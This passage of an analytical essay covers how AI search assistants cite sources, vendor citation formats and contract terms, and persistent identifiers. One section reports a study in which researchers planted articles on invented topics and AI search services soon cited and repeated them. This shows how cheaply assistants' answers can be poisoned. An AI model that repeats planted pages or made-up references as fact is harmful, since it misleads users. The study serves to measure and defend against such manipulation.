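Outsiders can skew citations without the index owner's help. Companies have long adapted their pages to rank well in search engines, and some now sell services that do the same for AI answers, called generative engine optimisation.

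Much of this is ordinary marketing, but it can mislead. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) examined 149,912 citations in answers about brands. Only 2.9% led to the brand's own website, while about 75% led to other companies in the same business. Among the cited articles, guides and similar pages, 35.7% were ranked lists, such as "best running shoes". A company can publish such a list with its own product first, and a reader who sees only the assistant's summary may not notice who wrote the list.

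To test how easily AI search services cite invented information, Liu and colleagues made up a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and published articles about it on public websites. Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the articles. The researchers also paid a marketing service $14 to publicise another invented topic, and one assistant cited the resulting posts within an hour.

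An invented concept is the easiest case, because no genuine page competes with the planted ones. The researchers also published articles that took a position on a subject people were already discussing. The table shows the results for each service from the day it first cited an article.

| Subject | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 62.9% | 32.2% |
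| Invented product | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on an existing subject | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Only some of the ten services cited the product and opinion articles, so these percentages overstate the effect across all ten. The experiment shows that assistants are vulnerable on subjects with little coverage, such as a new company or an obscure medical device. It gives much less reason to think that a few posts could change what assistants say about vaccines, and the researchers do not claim this.

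Satire can have the same effect by accident. Before Jake Paul boxed Anthony Joshua in December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. Only one of its several sources contained the claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

Index owners cannot keep out planted pages just by distrusting unfamiliar websites. On average, about eight of the ten websites that each service cited most often let ordinary users publish, including Reddit and YouTube. An owner who demoted all such sites would block many planted pages but would also lose useful first-hand advice, such as a plumber's explanation of why a particular boiler keeps losing pressure. ChatGPT's sudden move away from Reddit in August 2026 could have been a defence of this kind.

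### Whether differences between engines protect users

A supporter of competing private owners could reply that if assistants choose their sources differently, no single bias or deception reaches everyone. Liu and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared the 20 websites each service cited most often and found an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.20 between two services.

Suppose a planted page has a 10% chance of getting into any one assistant's answers. If everyone uses the same assistant, the page has a 10% chance of misleading them all. If people divide equally among five assistants whose mistakes are independent, the page still reaches 10% of them on average, but the chance that it reaches everyone falls to one in 100,000. Having several assistants also lets a careful reader check one's answer against another's.

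The calculation depends on independence, and the evidence for that is mixed. The invented concept got into eight of ten services. Google's AI search and Grok have different owners but shared eight of their ten most-cited websites. Zhang and colleagues found that different engines also returned many of the same malicious websites, such as those that spread harmful software, for the same query. For 85% of the pairs of engines, the average Jaccard similarity between these malicious sites was above 0.5. Such sites made up less than 0.4% of all the websites in the study, but variety in ordinary sources did little to protect users from them.

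Having a variety of assistants also protects people less when those assistants share an index. If ChatGPT still takes results from Google for its paying users, a page that Google drops could disappear from both ChatGPT's and Google's answers.

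## Whether open identifiers and citation formats loosen a vendor's hold

Readers can check the pages an answer cites, but they cannot see which pages the index left out. Supporters of open identifiers and citation formats want every assistant to cite sources in the same way, using identifiers that no company controls. They hope this would let readers check answers without the vendor's help and let developers change suppliers without rewriting their software. How far this works depends on what vendors supply with each citation and what their contracts let people do with it.

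### How the main interfaces return a source

When an application searches the web through OpenAI, the answer includes a record called a "url_citation" for each citation. Each record contains the page's address and title, and the positions of the characters in the answer that the source supports. Google's newer interface returns the same kind of record. In Google's example, the first 56 characters of an answer, "Spain won Euro 2024, defeating England 2-1 in the final", link to Al Jazeera, and the next sentence links to UEFA, which runs the tournament.

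These positions refer to the answer, not the source, so a reader who follows the link to a long page still has to find the passage. They are also easy to get wrong. Google's example for its older interface has the same 126-character answer, but the first citation ends at character 85 and the second at character 210, past the end of the answer. A program that used those numbers would insert the first link in the middle of the word "record".

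| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft Web IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The page's own address | The page's own address in the newer interface; a link through Google's servers in the older one | The page's own address | The page's own address |
| Title | The page's title | Usually just the site's name in Google's examples | The page's title | The page's title |
| Source text | None in the citation | None in the citation | Up to 150 characters; the rest is encrypted | Snippets and passages |
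| Required display | Visible, clickable citations | Citations in the text and in a list, plus Google's search suggestions | Visible, clickable citations, in an older version of Anthropic's documentation | A link to each source near the text |

Anthropic's quotation is the most useful of these features for a reader, even though the excerpt in the Claude Shannon example ended before his birthplace. A site's name is the least useful title, because if a link labelled "uefa.com" breaks, the reader does not know which UEFA article to look for.

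Some sources have no independent page. OpenAI's live data on sport, weather and finance appears under labels such as "oai-weather". In Google's cloud documentation, an answer about the weekend weather in Chicago cites a Google results page, which will show a different forecast a week later.

OpenAI also gives developers a list of every address a search retrieved, which is often longer than the list of citations. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers, can add the snippets the model consulted if the customer uses a reasoning model. This helps with a problem outside auditors face, because if an answer about a boiler cites a video instead of the manual, the developer can check whether the search returned the manual but the model didn't cite it. The list doesn't show why a search failed to return the manual, and readers see it only if the developer displays it.

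### What the contracts allow

Google and Microsoft attach conditions to the use of their search results. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), a developer may show an answer that draws on Google Search only to the person who asked, and must include Google's search suggestions, which are buttons that lead to Google's results page. Developers may not change how the buttons look, and the strip that holds them must be as wide as the answer. A start-up that builds an assistant on Google's index therefore has to advertise Google, a competitor, beside every answer that uses the index.

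Microsoft, by contrast, tells Web IQ customers not to credit it unless it asks them to. Readers then see links to the pages but may be unable to tell which index supplied them. None of the citation records described above has a field for the index's name, although adding one would be easy.

Storage rules also differ. Google lets developers keep the text of an answer for up to two years, for purposes such as displaying a user's chat history. Web IQ customers may keep chat histories for 30 days, or longer if they use an answer in internal work such as a memo. Microsoft's terms bar customers from storing any output of Grounding with Bing Search if they use it outside Microsoft's enterprise products. If a tenant relies on an assistant's answer about a deposit and ends up in court a year later, the assistant's maker may have had to delete the answer and its citations, so the tenant would need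 to have saved a copy.

The restrictions on reuse matter more for the argument about power. Google forbids developers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" its grounded answers, or to collect the links automatically for other purposes. Read literally, this would stop an auditor from using the interface to gather 10,000 citations and check them. Microsoft bans using Web IQ's results to evaluate language models or other services. Customers may test their own applications, but publishing a comparison of how several indexes respond to the same questions would probably break the rule. An open format makes such checks technically easy, but the service's owner can still forbid them by contract.

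Citations also produce click data, and Google's and Microsoft's rules for that data favour the index owner whether or not the citation format is open. Google does not let developers track which links their users click, so its customers cannot build up click records from the answers they buy. Microsoft requires Web IQ customers to report, within 15 minutes after each response, which results their assistant cited and which of those citations users acted on. A customer that fails to report is in breach of contract unless Microsoft has granted a waiver. Microsoft therefore learns from the users of every assistant that complies, which could help it catch up with Google.

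Some of Microsoft's conditions protect publishers. Web IQ customers may quote at most 200 characters from a source, or fewer if the website's owner sets a lower limit. They may not use results from a site that has blocked their own crawlers. If Microsoft enforces that rule, an AI company whose crawler is blocked by a newspaper can't buy the newspaper's articles through Bing instead. Customers must also pay any fees they owe to news publishers, and defend Microsoft if a publisher seeks those fees from Microsoft.

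### One claim, four references

An AI assistant might base a claim about Illinois law on paragraphs 21 and 22 of the *Yarbrough* decision. It could cite a law journal article about the decision by DOI, cite the decision itself by neutral citation, link to a web page that contains the decision, or link to that page through Google's servers.

| Reference | Who can resolve it | Can the reader find the passage? | What remains if the assistant's vendor closes its service |
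|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | Anyone, through doi.org, though the article may be behind a paywall | Only with a page number or quotation as well | The DOI still works |
| Neutral citation, 2017 IL 121367, ¶¶ 21-22 | Anyone with a copy of the decision | Yes, in any copy that keeps the court's paragraph numbers | The citation still works |
| Ordinary web address | Anyone, until the page moves | Only by searching the page | The link works until the site changes |
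| Link through Google's servers | Anyone, while Google keeps redirecting it | Only by searching the page | The name of the website |

A link through Google's servers works only as long as Google redirects it, even if the publisher's page never moves. If Google switched off the redirect service, every link that still worked would fail on the same day, whereas ordinary addresses fail one website at a time. Sudden closure is a real risk, since Microsoft's terms for Grounding with Bing Search outside its enterprise products let the company withdraw the service immediately on written notice.

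The DOI and the neutral citation both remain usable without the vendor, but they depend on other organisations. A DOI needs the resolver and a publisher that keeps the address current, while a neutral citation needs only a surviving copy of the decision. Copies are plentiful, and Harvard's Caselaw Access Project holds free, citable versions of older decisions from all 50 states, as Martin noted in a 2024 blog post, *Open and Timely Access to Final, Official, Citable U.S. Caselaw*.

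The neutral citation is also the only one of the four that leads to the exact passage. OpenAI's advice to developers on citations comes close to the system courts worked out in the 1990s. It recommends citing blocks of text, because a whole document is too broad to be useful and individual lines are harder for the model to cite correctly. It also recommends giving each source an identifier that stays the same across runs. But a label such as "block1" identifies a passage only within one developer's application. If publishers numbered their own paragraphs, as courts do, every assistant could cite the same passage in the same way.

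Software can drop the detail from a precise public reference. American statutes have numbered subsections, so a lawyer can cite 42 U.S.C. § 416(h)(1)(B)(i). But when Martin copied passages like this from four commercial research services in 2020, the citation supplied with each passage gave only the section, here § 416.

### Which errors an identifier can catch

A model sometimes writes a reference from memory, and the result can look right even if no such source exists. A persistent identifier makes a nonexistent source easier to detect. If a web address leads to an error page, the page may have moved or never existed. A DOI is meant to last, so if doi.org has no record of one, somebody has probably invented or mistyped it. The check is even simpler when a court numbers its decisions in order, because if it issued 250 decisions in a year, a citation to number 900 must be wrong.

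People invent identifiers too, and Crossref warns that several fake DOI organisations have appeared in recent years. Looking up one of their identifiers at doi.org should show that it is fake, because only the DOI Foundation's registration agencies can add records there.

A program should also compare the cited title and authors with those in the registry, because an invented DOI may belong to a real article on another subject. It can then look for a retraction, after which someone has to read the source.

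| Error | Does looking up the identifier catch it? |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Yes |
| The identifier belongs to a different source | Yes, if the program compares titles and authors |
| The journal has retracted the article | Yes, if the record includes the retraction |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | No |
| The source supports the claim, but a better one contradicts it | No |

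In a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 50 are to sources that do not exist and 150 are to real sources that do not support the claim. Looking up every identifier and removing the first 50 lowers the error rate from 20% to about 16% (150 of 950). Readers might trust the remaining citations more than that improvement justifies, because every link now leads to a real document.

Resoneo found unmatched home-page links in ChatGPT's answers. These links would pass the simplest check, which is whether the page exists, but a home page seldom supports a specific claim.

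A second language model could compare each claim with the passage it cites, which is much easier when the citation format includes the passage. The 150 characters in Anthropic's format are enough for a date but often too few for an argument. A 2025 answer in Google's cloud documentation included confidence scores, such as 0.87 for a sentence about temperatures. Readers can use these scores to find the weakest citations, but the scores come from the same company as the answer. An independent checker needs the source text, which some vendors leave out or encrypt.

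### A common format without a standards body

OpenAI's citation format, which gives an address, a label and character positions, is the nearest thing to a common format for assistants. Microsoft uses it, but Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, so Google's adoption of the same record in its newer interface is better evidence that the format is spreading. xAI, which makes Grok, also returns those three items. Parallel, which sells web search to developers, copies OpenAI's format so that software written for OpenAI works unchanged with its own service. Anthropic still uses a different format.

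OpenAI can change its format without anyone else's approval. But it has less power than West had over legal citation, because a competitor can copy a few field names without buying anything. If OpenAI made its format worse, Parallel and Google could keep using the old one.

The other standards now in development, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force's drafts and Really Simple Licensing, mostly deal with permission. Even if a licence has an attribution clause, an assistant needs a way to identify the document and the passage.

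OpenAI's format could already do part of this. Its address field can hold a DOI link, so an assistant that found a journal article could cite the DOI without waiting for a new standard. The format would need extra fields for a paragraph number, a quotation, or the date the assistant read the page. The date would help a reader who finds that the text has since changed.

### Checking, switching and what the index returns

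An open format can lower the cost of leaving a supplier. A developer will generally stay with its current index as long as

p ≤ p′ + q + S/N,

where p is the current supplier's price per 1,000 searches, p′ is a rival's price, q is the extra amount the developer would pay per 1,000 searches for the current supplier's better results, S is the one-off cost of switching, and N is the number of searches, in thousands, over which the developer spreads that cost.

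Suppose a rival charges $10 per 1,000 searches, and switching to it would cost a developer $24,000, spread over six million searches. Switching then adds $4 per 1,000 searches, so if the two indexes are equally good, the current supplier can charge up to $14 before the developer leaves. If a common format cuts the cost of switching to $3,000, the limit falls to $10.50. But if the current supplier's results are worth an extra $20 per 1,000 searches to the developer, the limit falls only from $34 to $30.50. The format reduces the switching cost (S) but not the quality advantage (q), which depends on the pages in the index and how well its owner ranks them.

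Developers can already separate the citation format from the index to some extent. Anthropic lets them supply their own search results, which Claude cites the same way as pages from its built-in search. For example, a company could connect Claude to Ecosia and Qwant's index without changing the rest of its application.

Existing conversations are harder to move. When Claude uses its built-in search, Anthropic encrypts most of the source text it returns, and only Anthropic's systems can decrypt it. A developer who moves a conversation to another company's model can take the answers, links and short quotations, but has to fetch the pages again, and some will have changed by then.

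Legal publishing suggests that open citation formats alone will not make people switch vendors. More than 20 US states now issue public citations, but most American judges still use Westlaw. Open identifiers also do not improve search, because a DOI identifies an article the index returned but cannot retrieve one it missed.

Open identifiers are still worth having because they cost little and make other remedies work better. The American judgment gives Google's competitors licences that end after five years, and a competitor that has used a common format throughout will find it easier to move to its own index when its licence ends. A regulator that suspects an assistant of favouring its owner's sites can compare citations from several companies much more easily if the records use the same format. Readers benefit even if no supplier loses a customer, because they can reject an invented source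 in seconds.

The contracts would be a bigger obstacle than the format. A standard format for addresses and titles is of little use to an auditor who is not allowed to collect them, or to a user whose records disappear after 30 days. Regulators that already set the terms on which Google shares search data could also require index owners to allow independent checks of citations and longer storage of the answers that contain them. Owners could fairly object if people used that permission to copy the index, but a rule could let auditors store citations while forbidding their use to build a competing search service.
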